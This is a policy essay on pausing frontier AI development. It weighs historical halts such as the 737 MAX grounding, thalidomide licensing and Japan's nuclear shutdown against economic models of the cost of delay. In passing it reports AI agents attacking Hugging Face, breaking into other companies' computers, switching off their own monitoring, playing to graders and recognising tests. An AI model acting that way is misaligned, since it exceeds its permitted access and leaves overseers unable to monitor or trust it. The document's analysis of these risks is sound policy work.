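### Stopping a product until it passes a test

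On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia. That December the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer about fifteen more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. A second MAX crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, bringing the total deaths to 346. WRVO's *For Boeing, Costs Of Grounding Jets Have Only Just Begun* (2019) reports that the FAA grounded the model three days later, after Europe, China and other countries had done so.

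The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX lasted twenty months. The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020) shows how much regulators could check before they lifted the grounding. Investigators identified seven safety issues behind the two crashes. Boeing redesigned the flight software to rely on two computers at once, and engineers tested what happened when parts of it failed. Pilots from four airlines tried the new procedures, and officials audited the software and flew the aircraft. The head of the FAA took the new training and then flew the plane for two hours.

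By January 2020, Boeing had put the cost of the 737 Max grounding at $18 billion (Fortune, 2020). A later tally in the Hartford Business Journal's *Boeing’s 737 Max debacle could be the most expensive corporate blunder ever* came to $20.7 billion, before most of the legal claims. At $10 million a life, that is equivalent to about 2,070 deaths, or twelve more crashes like the first two. The comparison is rough, since some of the money went on repairs that the aircraft needed anyway. Even so, hardly anyone now argues that regulators should have let the 737 Max keep flying. Governments do sometimes impose an enormous loss on a powerful company, at least when the fault is widely known and travellers can use other planes.

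A disaster can lead to a permanent requirement to test first, as it did in drug licensing. A West German company began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and many women took it for morning sickness. It caused severe malformations, most visibly of the arms and legs, in more than 10,000 babies. The company withdrew it in West Germany in November 1961, after a paediatrician, Widukind Lenz, traced the injuries to the drug. Most American families escaped because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), repeatedly asked the manufacturer for better evidence of safety and refused to approve the drug without it.

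Before 1962, a company could sell a new drug if the FDA hadn't objected within a set time. Congress then changed the law to require the agency's approval, and companies had to prove with controlled trials that a drug was effective as well as safe. Existing drugs mostly stayed on sale while the FDA reviewed them, but each new one had to wait for its own results. There was no general halt, because every company knew what it had to do to get a product approved.

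The 1962 law that required drugmakers to prove their drugs worked also harmed some patients. The economist Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that the number of new drugs reaching the American market each year had fallen by more than half, and argued that patients had lost more from missing treatments than they had gained from avoiding useless ones. He probably blamed the law for too much of the decline, since new drugs became scarcer in Britain as well. But some patients certainly die because of delays, and they are harder to identify than the children thalidomide injured.

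### Halts that did more harm than expected

European governments stopped approving genetically modified crops in 1998 without passing a law. The public was already wary of official reassurances about food after the mad cow disease epidemic. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new approvals until the European Union had rules for labelling and tracing the crops. The EU approved no new genetically modified products from October 1998 until May 2004, although its own scientific committees had given favourable opinions on several.

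The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization about the EU's delays in approving genetically modified crops. In 2006 a panel ruled that the EU had operated a de facto moratorium and caused "undue delay" in its approval procedures. It also found that bans in six EU countries lacked a proper risk assessment. The panel did not decide whether the crops were safe, or deny that the EU could require approval for them. Its ruling would not bind a government that paused AI, because it rested on an agreement about food safety and plant and animal health.

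The new labelling rules met the governments' stated condition and imports resumed, but farming of the crops never really recovered. Companies had cancelled research projects and moved field trials elsewhere, and in 2015 the EU let its members opt out of growing approved crops, which more than half of them did. The governments had tied the restart to labelling, but many of their voters objected to the crops themselves, so meeting the condition did little to settle the dispute. Politicians who paused AI because their voters disliked it could be in the same position even after researchers solved alignment.

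The best measurements of the harm from a halt come from nuclear power. After the accident at Fukushima in March 2011, Japan's reactors closed one by one for inspection, and local authorities would not let them reopen. The government created a new regulator and stricter safety standards, and the first reactor to meet them restarted in August 2015. Meanwhile, power companies burned imported fossil fuel, and electricity became more expensive.

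*Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) estimates how many people died because Japan's nuclear shutdown after the Fukushima accident raised electricity prices. Prices rose more, by up to 38%, in regions that had depended more on nuclear power, so the paper compares electricity use and deaths across regions. Where prices rose most, people used less electricity and more of them died in very cold weather. The paper estimates at least 1,280 extra deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 cities that hold 28% of Japan's population. Radiation from the accident will eventually kill about 130 people, by one estimate, and the evacuation killed about 1,230. Because the 1,280 deaths cover only those 21 cities, the shutdown probably caused more deaths nationwide than the accident did, even before counting the effects of air pollution.

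Germany's halt to nuclear power began as a pause in March 2011, when the government ordered the country's oldest reactors to close for three months while experts reviewed their safety. That summer parliament made the closures permanent and set dates for shutting the rest. A German court later ruled that the original order to close one of the plants had been unlawful.

In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (2019), Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha trained a model on hourly power plant records to predict how each plant would have run if the reactors had stayed open. Coal and imported electricity had replaced most of the lost power. They estimated that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year, and put the total cost at $12 billion a year, far more than any plausible saving from fewer accidents and less waste. The German estimate of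 deaths was calculated from pollution, whereas the Japanese study used death records, so the German figure depends more on assumptions.

Neither study can count the accidents that the closures may have prevented. But reactors had been running for decades, so people had a fair idea of how often they failed and how much harm a failure did. Nobody has such a record for systems more capable than their makers. The studies are therefore weak evidence that halting AI would be a mistake, but good evidence that anyone proposing a halt should work out what people would use instead. A halt to frontier training would be less disruptive than closing a power station because existing models would stay in use. However, it could leave the next advance to a less careful developer, much as closing reactors left coal to supply the power.

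### A ban that one signatory secretly broke

The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in March 1975, a month after Asilomar. President Nixon had already ended the American programme in 1969, partly because the United States had nuclear weapons and didn't need biological ones. The treaty permanently bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons. Imperiale and Casadevall credit it with limits that have kept people safe from biological warfare, and note that there is no documented case of one state attacking another with a biological agent since it took effect.

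They also note that the Biological Weapons Convention has no provisions for verification, but they don't mention that the Soviet Union secretly violated it. The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's sponsors, yet it was already building up a weapons programme under a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people and made anthrax, plague and smallpox into weapons. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the army had caused the outbreak.

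Fredrickson records that at the end of Asilomar, a Soviet delegate said that a politically divided world could still have an undivided scientific community. He may well have meant it, but the Soviet government gained from other countries' restraint, and former members of the programme have said they assumed the Americans were cheating too. A pause in AI that relied on promises would be open to the same abuse and suspicion.

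### How AI compares on five features

| Case | Who had the capability | Substitutes | Could outsiders see cheating? | Commercial and military value | Test for safe resumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | A modest number of laboratories, mostly on public grants | Other experiments | Seldom, except through gossip and publication | Low at the time | None, so containment rules |
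| Gain-of-function research, 2014–17 and since 2025 | Few laboratories | Safer experiments for some questions | Mostly, where the government paid | Low commercial, some military | None, so case-by-case review |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2019–20 | One manufacturer | Other aircraft | Yes | Very high commercial | Yes |
| Drug licensing since 1962 | Many companies | Older drugs, sometimes nothing | Usually | High commercial | Yes, clinical trials |
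| Mirror bacteria, since 2024 | Nobody yet | Mirror molecules | Probably not | Low so far | None |
| Modified crops in the EU, 1998–2004 | A few seed companies | Ordinary crops | Yes, by testing plants | High commercial | Yes, but governments didn't accept it |
| Nuclear power after 2011 | A few utilities | Coal, gas and using less | Yes | High commercial | Yes in Japan, none in Germany |
| Biological weapons, since 1975 | Several states | Nuclear weapons | No | Disputed military | Not applicable, as the ban is permanent |
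| Frontier AI | A handful of companies, mainly in the US and China | Existing models and narrow AI, for many uses | Partly | Very high for both | None |

AI does fairly well on the first two features. A handful of companies is few enough to regulate, and most customers could go on using the models they already have. The third feature gives a mixed result, because a large data centre is hard to hide but the work inside it can't be seen from outside. How much inspectors could learn about that work depends on the design of a pause.

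The last two columns are discouraging because none of the successful halts combined great commercial and military value with the lack of a test for restarting, and frontier AI has both problems. The MAX grounding shows that a government can stop something extremely valuable if it has such a test, and the recombinant DNA moratorium shows that people can manage without one if they aren't giving up much. Eight cases are too few to establish a rule, so this doesn't prove that a pause would fail, but the claim that history shows it would work relies on easier cases.

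The choice of cases can also mislead. Asilomar is famous because it went smoothly, and lists of successful restraint leave out appeals that everyone ignored, such as the 2023 letter asking for a six-month AI pause. A list drawn up in 1985 would probably have counted the Biological Weapons Convention as a clear success, because defectors hadn't yet revealed the secret Soviet program. Opponents of a pause benefit from a different bias, because economists can count deaths after a reactor closes but can't count the deaths a halt prevents. Nobody can calculate from these examples how often halts succeed, and a speaker who mentions only one has probably picked it because it supports their conclusion.

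### Whether AI is like an aircraft

The most influential comparison comes from Amodei, whose company would have to obey the rules he proposes. *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if companies design them badly. It proposes regulation modelled on the FAA. Independent testers would examine every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power, looking for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could block or reverse a model's release if the risk was unacceptable.

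The FAA could ground the Boeing 737 MAX within days because it already had the legal power to do so, and no American official has such power over AI. Aviation also has a strong tradition of paperwork that outsiders can check. Kierans and colleagues point to DO-178C, a standard that requires companies to document aircraft software throughout its life, and argue that such rules have helped innovation by clarifying who is liable.

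The comparison is weakest when an inspector has to decide whether a product is safe. Auditors of the Boeing 737 MAX checked that programmers had correctly written each safety requirement into the code. They couldn't check a neural network this way, because it has no lines of code that correspond to each requirement. Engineers also understand why aircraft fly and can list the main ways they fail, and an aircraft doesn't behave differently because it is on a test flight. Advocates of a pause therefore object that licensing requires a known safety test, which AI lacks.

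That objection is right about alignment but otherwise too broad. Testers can find out whether a model can break into computer networks or help someone make a pathogen, and a regulator could refuse to license one that can. It could also license a model that was plainly too weak to do serious damage, whether or not it was aligned. A model that has dangerous abilities but has behaved well in every test is harder to judge, because it may have recognised the tests. As models improve, more of them will be like this, and a regulator that refused them all would in effect impose a pause.

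Amodei's proposal is also milder than aircraft certification in one respect. A company needs the FAA's permission before a prototype flies, even with only test pilots on board. Amodei would let the government block deployment, but that would be too late to prevent an incident like the attack on Hugging Face. A system that matched aviation's would also require a permit for internal use.

Certification can also fail badly. Majority staff on the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated the MAX for eighteen months. Their report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), blamed faulty assumptions at Boeing and "grossly insufficient oversight" by an FAA that had grown too close to the company. Boeing and the FAA had suggested that the aircraft complied with the rules, and the staff replied that if a compliant aircraft can crash twice in five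 months, the rules are broken. The FAA had let Boeing's own employees do much of the certifying. Amodei would let private organisations evaluate models under government supervision, which could create a similar problem if developers chose and paid their evaluators.

Aviation could recover after two aircraft crashed because investigators found out why and everyone else learned from it. Air travel became safe largely through a century of such investigations, but this method doesn't work for an accident that nobody survives. Amodei accepts that the most powerful AI systems may soon look less like aircraft and more like "weaponizable nuclear materials", and that they might then need stricter rules, but he doesn't think governments should write those rules yet. Congress can take years to pass a law, as he also complains, so there is a good case for writing the rules before they are needed.

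### Which cases support a pause

Mirror bacteria and recombinant DNA are the precedents that most support a pause. In both cases, scientists decided that uncertainty was a good enough reason to wait, even though no one had been hurt and there was no safety test. The mirror bacteria appeal is the stronger precedent for waiting under uncertainty because the feared harm is global and irreversible. The recombinant DNA pause is better evidence that a halt can end, though the scientists who ended it at Asilomar wanted to get back to work. For the same reason, an AI pause would not deserve much trust if the companies could vote on when to resume.

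The thalidomide and 737 MAX cases support licensing. They show that a regulator can let a dangerous industry grow while keeping individual products off the market, provided the regulator knows what evidence to ask for. The MAX case also supports an emergency power to halt a model after an incident, and suggests using it after the first serious warning instead of the second. The gain-of-function pauses are a mixed case because officials stopped the work without a safety test, then replaced the halt with a kind of licence. Their main lesson is that a pause should define the forbidden work narrowly and that officials should meet the review deadline.

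The other three cases count against both policies. European governments had a licensing system for modified crops but stalled it for years without openly deciding to. A legislature that chose licensing for AI could still end up with an unplanned halt in the same way. In Japan, licensing failed before the shutdown. Kierans and colleagues cite research that found nuclear officials before Fukushima practised "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable facts while following formal procedures. The shutdown that followed also killed people. A government willing to run a weapons programme like Biopreparat would ignore a licensing requirement as readily as it ignored a ban.

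## Estimating the cost of delay

The reactor closures in Japan and Germany caused deaths because people lost a useful source of electricity. A pause in AI development could cause many more if the technology proves as good at medicine as its makers hope. A pause is worthwhile if the reduction in the chance of catastrophe, multiplied by what the catastrophe would destroy, exceeds the benefits lost through delay plus any risk the pause adds.

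### One year's deaths against everyone's

About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent all of those deaths, and a one-year pause would delay it by a full year, the pause would result in 60 million deaths, which is 0.75% of the 8 billion that extinction would cause. In expected lives, the pause breaks even if it cuts the chance of extinction by 0.75 percentage points. If it also adds 0.25 points of extinction risk, perhaps by giving a careless rival the lead, it has to remove a full point elsewhere to break even.

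To be worthwhile, a pause must cut the total risk by 0.75 percentage points for each year it lasts. A one-year pause would therefore have to remove three-quarters of the risk if the total is 1%, but just under 4% of it if the total is 20%. Even a pause that removed the risk completely would do more harm than good if it lasted longer than about 16 months at 1% risk, or about 27 years at 20%. The best time to end a pause is earlier, once another year's work would cut the risk by less than 0.75 points.

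No serious forecast has AI preventing every death. A slow roll-out doesn't by itself reduce the number of lives lost to a delay, since delaying the start by a year delays every later stage by a year. But existing models would stay on sale during a pause, and development of narrow ones might continue, so the loss is only the extra lives that more capable general models would have saved.

| What counts | Lost in a one-year delay | Lost in extinction | Break-even cut in the chance of extinction |
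|---|---|---|---|
| Lives, if AI would prevent every death | 60 million | 8 billion | 0.75 points |
| Lives, if AI would prevent a third of deaths | 20 million | 8 billion | 0.25 points |
| Years of ordinary life | 1.2 billion | 320 billion | about 0.4 points |
| Lives, including 10¹⁶ future people | 60 million | 10¹⁶ | 0.0000006 points |

The third row assumes that people who die this year would otherwise have lived another 20 years on average, while the average person alive has about 40 years left. Counting years of life favours a pause because the people who die are mostly old. But if AI let everyone live for centuries, a death during the pause would take away as many years of life as a death in the catastrophe, and the answer would return to 0.75.

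Counting future generations makes the benefits lost almost irrelevant, but it gives the same enormous weight to any extinction risk the pause adds. The case for pausing then depends on whether it lowers the total chance of extinction from all causes. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) analyses that trade-off. If the other threats that safe AI could remove carry the 0.1% annual chance of extinction assumed earlier, waiting another year is worthwhile as long as it cuts the risk from AI by more than about 0.1 percentage points. Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational to accept a risk of a few per cent, and noted that selfish people who wanted to survive should accept even more risk.

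A pause is much harder to justify under this rule if the catastrophe falls short of extinction. Suppose the disaster would kill 80 million people and the AI would prevent every death. A one-year delay would then have to cut the chance of disaster by 75 percentage points to be worthwhile. So someone who expects AI to end death, and to cause no disaster worse than a bad pandemic, should oppose a pause.

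### Growth against survival

AI could also make people richer, and the economist Charles Jones (2023) asks in *The A.I. Dilemma* how much risk of extinction they should accept in exchange. In the simpler of his two models, he assumes that AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year and that each year of using it carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. He values a year of an average American's life at about $250,000, or six times what that person consumes in a year. As people get richer, a year of life becomes more valuable relative to what they consume, so the gamble becomes less attractive. They should stop using AI when a year of life is worth ten times their annual consumption, because a 1% chance of death then cancels out a 10% gain in consumption.

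How soon people should stop depends on how quickly extra money loses its value, which economists measure with a coefficient. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing (log utility), the coefficient is 1, and people should run the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the coefficient is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of 4%. Under either coefficient, they should never start if the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%. Jones says he made up both annual risks.

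His second model replaces the annual risk with a one-time risk when people first adopt the AI. The table gives the highest chance of extinction worth accepting.

| What AI provides | Coefficient of 2 | Coefficient of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of 10% a year | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption at once | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Growth of 10% a year and half the death rate | 29.0% | 26.5% |

Even infinite wealth hardly raises the limit on acceptable risk, because money can only do so much for anyone. Halving the death rate raises that limit greatly, because it doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200, and extra years of life don't lose their value as extra money does. On these figures, someone who puts the danger at 10% should refuse an AI that only makes people rich but accept one that also gives them another century of life. Legislators weighing the claimed benefits of AI should therefore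 scrutinize the medical claims most closely.

These limits apply to a choice between using AI and never using it. Jones notes that it may be best to delay while safety work can still lower the risk, and to apply his calculation only when it no longer can. A limit of 29% is therefore no argument against waiting a year. Houlden's *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (2024) extended the model to cover pauses, but he later found a mistake in his code. In the corrected version, some pause is best for certain values. The correction is a good reason not to rely heavily on any single result of this kind.

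### Adopting a dangerous technology slowly

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman model an economy of many industries that can each switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one. The new technology may turn out to be disastrous, and some of the industries that have switched by then can't switch back. People learn how dangerous the technology is as time passes, and each year without a disaster makes one less likely.

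In the worked example, the chance of disaster starts at 20%. If a disaster is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average. When it does, half of the industries that have switched cannot switch back, and the damage in each is between one and five times its output. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance falls to about 8%. The best policy starts with the industries where the damage would be smallest and takes about 40 years to reach the last one.

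That result assumes the technology improves by 2.6% a year. At 3.8%, the best policy takes almost 60 years. Faster improvement calls for a slower transition because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. It also puts more of the benefits in the distant future, so a short delay takes away a smaller share of them. The result reverses where the damage is small compared with the output. Companies left to themselves switch too early because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest keeping the technology out of the most dangerous industries until people are more confident that it is safe.

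The harms Acemoglu and Lensman consider include disinformation, unemployment and cyberattacks, and they model the use of a technology, not its invention. Their result therefore supports slow deployment much more directly than a halt to training. They also assume that people learn about the danger at the same rate no matter how much they use the technology. They acknowledge that if people learn more by using it, it might be better to try it early in a few places. Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, finds that liability after the event often works better than restrictions beforehand, though liability can't help with a disaster nobody survives.

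### Bostrom's two answers

Both sides can cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*. Bostrom pointed out that a civilisation spread across the galaxies could support a vast number of happy lives, so every year of delay loses an enormous amount of value. But he argued that the future is so long that the chance of reaching it matters far more than when we reach it. He estimated that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point was worth a delay of more than ten million years, and concluded that utilitarians should put safety ahead of speed.

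In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) counts only people who are already alive. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation. Doing nothing is also dangerous, since 170,000 people die every day. He supposes that superintelligence would keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, raising remaining life expectancy from 40 years to about 1,400. Launching at once would then increase life expectancy unless the chance that AI kills everyone is above 97%, because even 3% of 1,400 years is 42 years. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

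The 97% figure is a poor argument against a pause because it compares launching now with never launching. It also adds up years of life regardless of who gets them. Bostrom says in a footnote that the risk could be read as the expected share of humanity that dies. By that arithmetic, it would be acceptable to kill 97% of people for certain so that the rest could live 1,400 years. He doesn't recommend this, and goes on to use more careful models.

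The most useful of these asks how long to wait while safety work reduces the danger. If *m₀* is today's annual death rate, *m₁* the death rate after a successful launch, and *r* the rate at which safety work shrinks the risk, people should wait until the chance of catastrophe has fallen to

(*m₀* − *m₁*) / (*m₀* + *r*).

If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, waiting is worthwhile only while the risk is above about 19%. Someone who puts the initial risk at 20% should wait eight months, and someone who puts it at 5% shouldn't wait at all.

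But the formula's death rate is too high for short delays. Bostrom sets *m₀* at 2.5% a year so that people live another 40 years on average. That implies 200 million deaths in the first year, more than three times the number he gives at the start of the paper. Most people alive today are unlikely to die soon. Using the actual rate of about 0.75% in the same formula gives much longer waits.

| Initial risk | Share of the risk removed each year | Best wait at 2.5% | Best wait at 0.75% |
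|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | None | None |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 11 years |
| 5% | 50% | 7 months | 2.4 years |
| 20% | 50% | 2.6 years | 4.4 years |

The 11 years is slightly too long, because people would age while they waited and their death rate would rise. Even so, with realistic near-term deaths, Bostrom's own method supports a pause of several years for someone who puts the risk at 20%, or at 5% if safety work is quick. The answer also depends on other assumptions. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the eight-month wait becomes 2.6 years if people discount the future by 3% annually, and disappears if they also expect life after AI to be twice as good. Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the numbers.

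His practical advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning get to a very capable system quickly, then pause before releasing it. He expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have the actual system to study, then to slow as they run out of easy problems. Across eight scenarios with an initial risk of 20%, the best pause at that stage lasts between zero and 1.3 years. But in his model the danger comes only from launching the system. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during internal testing, before any launch. If building and studying a system can itself cause a catastrophe, a pause that starts once the system exists may be too late.

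Waiting also harms some people more than others. Bostrom argues that old, sick and poor people should generally want AI sooner, since they have less to lose and less time. Jones similarly finds that people with little money have more reason to gamble on becoming richer. But few people think only of themselves, and many older people would give up some chance of a longer life to protect their grandchildren. Häggström, who is 58, calls accelerating AI in present circumstances "abhorrent" in *Full speed ahead*.

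### Whether alignment research needs stronger models

All these calculations depend on whether waiting makes AI safer. In a 2023 essay, Nora Belrose argued that a pause would do the opposite. Engineers rarely get a complicated system right first time, so they need to build it, see what goes wrong and fix it. A pause would leave alignment researchers testing their ideas on GPT-4 or weaker models, which she thought people could already align fairly well. (She also expected development to move to less careful countries.)

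Her evidence was the period before 2020, when researchers had nothing resembling a general intelligence to study. They worked on theory and toy experiments, and much of that work proved irrelevant to the systems companies later built. She feared that a pause would bring back those conditions, and that plausible mistakes would become orthodoxy because no experiment could refute them.

That history supports a narrower conclusion than hers. Researchers before 2020 had no capable models, whereas researchers in a pause would keep all the existing ones. In 2023, Karnofsky thought, in *We're Not Ready*, that people could learn a huge amount about alignment from the models they already had. The case for that view is much stronger now. Nobody could say of the models of 2026 what Belrose said of GPT-4, that it is hard to imagine them being much better aligned, because some have broken into other companies'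 computers and switched off their own monitoring.

She is right that researchers would eventually run out of things to learn from existing models. Some failures appear only in more capable models, and a method that works on today's models may fail on the next ones. This limits the useful length of a pause but doesn't rule one out. Karnofsky would end the pause once developers knew how to go a little further with negligible risk, then pause again before going beyond that. Researchers would regularly get stronger models to study and have time to act on what they found before the next ones arrived. He thought the whole process might take decades. On the harshest count of lives, a twenty-year delay would have to reduce the risk by 15 percentage points to be justified, so it makes sense only to someone who thinks the danger is large. Karnofsky put the danger somewhere between 10% and 90%.

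### Catching up after a pause

Chipmakers would keep improving their products during a pause, and researchers might keep inventing better training methods. Developers could then use all of these advances at once when the pause ended. Belrose considers sudden jumps in capability the main source of danger from misaligned AI, because people would have little time to notice and correct a problem. She calculated that if the computing power a dollar buys kept doubling every two and a half years, a ten-year delay would make AI systems at least 16 times faster.

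A shorter pause would store up much less. At the same rate, computing power per dollar would rise by about a third in one year and three-quarters in two. Companies would also buy more chips, so the computing power available for a single training run could grow faster than that.

Karnofsky's ideal pause would stop training, production of more of the most useful chips, and research into better training methods. He feared that otherwise, once the pause ended, progress might be much faster than if nobody had paused. He thought an American moratorium on the largest training runs would probably do good even if it didn't restrict hardware, provided that Congress passed it with broad public support and meant it to last until the science improved. He thought a loosely enforced executive order that the next president might cancel would probably do harm. He held both views with little confidence, and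 he disclosed a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through his wife, who is Anthropic's president.

Lifting the pause in stages would also help. A regulator could let developers increase the computing power in their largest training runs by a fixed amount each year, regardless of how many chips they had stockpiled. Belrose doubts that real governments would manage this carefully. Her doubt is partly supported by earlier halts, since in several cases the work restarted late or not at all.

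Opponents who argue that stored-up chips and methods would let developers catch up suddenly after a pause should also lower their estimate of the harm from delay. If developers returned to where they would have been anyway, a one-year pause would delay AI's benefits by less than a year. If they caught up completely before AI began to cure major diseases, the pause would cause few deaths. A legislator can reasonably fear either a long delay or a sudden catch-up, but the more developers catch up, the shorter the delay.

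### "Pause to do what?"

In September 2026, Senator Sanders called for an immediate pause and quoted the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's description of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Patel replied that pausing now would make an AI takeover more likely, according to Tech Times UK's *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (2026). He asked, "Pause to do what?", and said he would support a pause to ensure that the systems about to start rapid self-improvement were well monitored, robustly aligned and able to align their successors. But he thought a global halt would be hard to sustain while computing power accumulated.

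Part of the answer is a list of work that researchers could do on existing models:

- repeat the o3 experiment on other models, to learn whether training usually makes them keener to please the grader;
- find out why OpenAI's agents weakened its monitoring;
- make monitors that read a model's internal activity reliable enough to be the main defence;
- write tests for failures that don't yet have one;
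- have weaker models align stronger ones across a wider gap than in the Claude Sonnet 5 trial, and with an independent audit;
- protect models from theft, which Karnofsky expected to take years.

Researchers couldn't test whether any of this worked on models more capable than the ones they had. They would also need permission to retrain existing models, and Belrose is right that alignment work often makes a model more capable. A rule against every capability improvement would therefore block much of the safety work as well as the dangerous development.

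A pause wouldn't make anyone do this work, either. Companies that couldn't train new models might move their staff to selling the old ones. A legislature that stopped development without paying for research could incur the full cost of delay and get very little in return. Patel's question is therefore a fair test of any particular bill.

His objection to the timing is harder to answer. If a month of safety work is worth more when AI is about to improve itself, it makes sense to save the pause for then. Bostrom and Karnofsky both warn that a false alarm might also leave people less willing to stop later. But somebody would have to recognise the right moment, and governments would have to act within weeks. If Amodei is right about how soon a swarm could take over the internet, those governments may have less than a year. Pausing too late could be fatal, which is worse than wasting some time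 and goodwill on an early pause, so anyone unsure of the date should lean towards stopping early.

### A pause that never ends

Bostrom worries that a short moratorium could harden into a permanent ban. He compares this to standing beside cold water and always deciding to swim later. Whoever controls the restart may be young and healthy enough to have good personal reasons to wait another few decades, and their successors may feel the same. He thinks the risk is smallest when a leading company pauses alone, because its rivals soon catch up and the pause ends, and greatest under a strict global agreement, which would leave nowhere for development to continue.

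It has happened before, with Germany's reactors and, in effect, with Europe's modified crops.

Katja Grace, who later led the best-known survey of AI researchers, argued for slowing AI in a 2022 essay. She wrote that societies often hold back a particular technology without opposing technology in general, and that refusing to build an AI likely to destroy the world is no more backward than refusing radioactive toothpaste. One of her examples was a vaccine against group A streptococcus, a bacterium that kills about half a million people a year. American regulators blocked human trials of such vaccines from the 1970s until the 2000s. The case shows that a long halt can end, but because this one lasted decades, Bostrom could also fairly cite it in support of his argument.

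The better reply is that AI has far more commercial and military value than a vaccine or a modified crop. Companies and armed forces would constantly press to resume development, and Bostrom accepts that competition would probably prevent an endless delay unless one body controlled the decision. Critics often say both that a pause would soon collapse and that it would last for ever, which are each possible but can't both be likely.

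How bad a permanent ban would be again depends on whether future generations count. If only people alive today count, and AI would prevent all their deaths, then they would all eventually die under a ban, and each percentage point of risk that a pause becomes permanent is about as bad as a percentage point of extinction risk. If future generations count too, a ban is much less bad than extinction, because the survivors can reverse it. People who expect the most from AI therefore have the most reason to insist on a firm plan for restarting development, such as having the pause expire unless legislators vote to renew it.

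## Deciding whether to stop when rivals may not

Competition makes a permanent pause unlikely and could make a temporary one useless. If other developers carry on, whoever stops may delay the danger very little and lose influence over what happens next. The severity of this problem depends heavily on whether a single company, a single country or a group of states is pausing.

### If one company stops

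If a frontier company stopped today, its rivals would still have models almost as good as its own. Qi Ruifeng (祁, 2026) reports in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?") that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65 on the newest index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon both score 62. When Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that this would delay dangerous capabilities by two or three days. A complete halt would gain more time because it would also stop the smaller-scale research that Anthropic continued, but its closest rivals would soon make up most of the difference.

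Amodei thinks a careful company does more good by continuing to compete. He tells recruits to let the companies they turned down know which safety practice drew them to Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in it. He admits that this "race to the top" works best for the company in the lead, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Recruiting pressure may well spread practices that are easy to adopt, such as giving outside evaluators access, but it is unlikely to make companies halt, because halting would hurt them far more than losing a few recruits.

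Anthropic's promises have changed as competition has grown. Its first safety policy, in 2023, committed the company to pause if its models became too capable for its safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that such commitments made little sense while competitors raced ahead.

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's stock market debut, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the February decision. More than 1,000 people signed within a week, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker.

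Amodei defends Anthropic by saying it has often given up revenue or part of its lead for safety. That may be true, but it doesn't answer the criticism. A company that feared the race but thought it useless to stop alone would behave much as Anthropic does, and so would a company that mainly wanted to win. Legislators don't need to decide which description fits, because either kind of company can withdraw a voluntary promise just when keeping it would mean losing revenue or falling behind rivals.

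A company might still lose less by slowing down than its managers fear. Parrack (2026) points out in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. OpenAI has also had to notify more than 100 organisations of misaligned activity by its agents. A steadier pace might have prevented some of these problems.

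### If only the United States stops

The competition objection is much more serious when a whole country stops. Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, because Chinese projects would otherwise pull ahead. As quoted in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), he fears that Chinese developers would take the alignment risks that American companies are trying to prevent. If they got away with it, he argues, China would be able to "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones.

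James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, made a similar argument in 2025, quoted in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026). He wrote that a moratorium would hold back innovation, strengthen bureaucracies and "hand an enormous advantage to China". He pointed out that Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, had announced a plan to reach superintelligence, backed by more than $53 billion of investment.

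The objection holds even if Chinese developers are as careful as American ones. An American pause would then leave the danger about the same and change only who controlled the result. Recursive self-improvement strengthens the objection, because the first country to automate AI research might pull further ahead every month, and a lead lost during a short pause could be impossible to regain.

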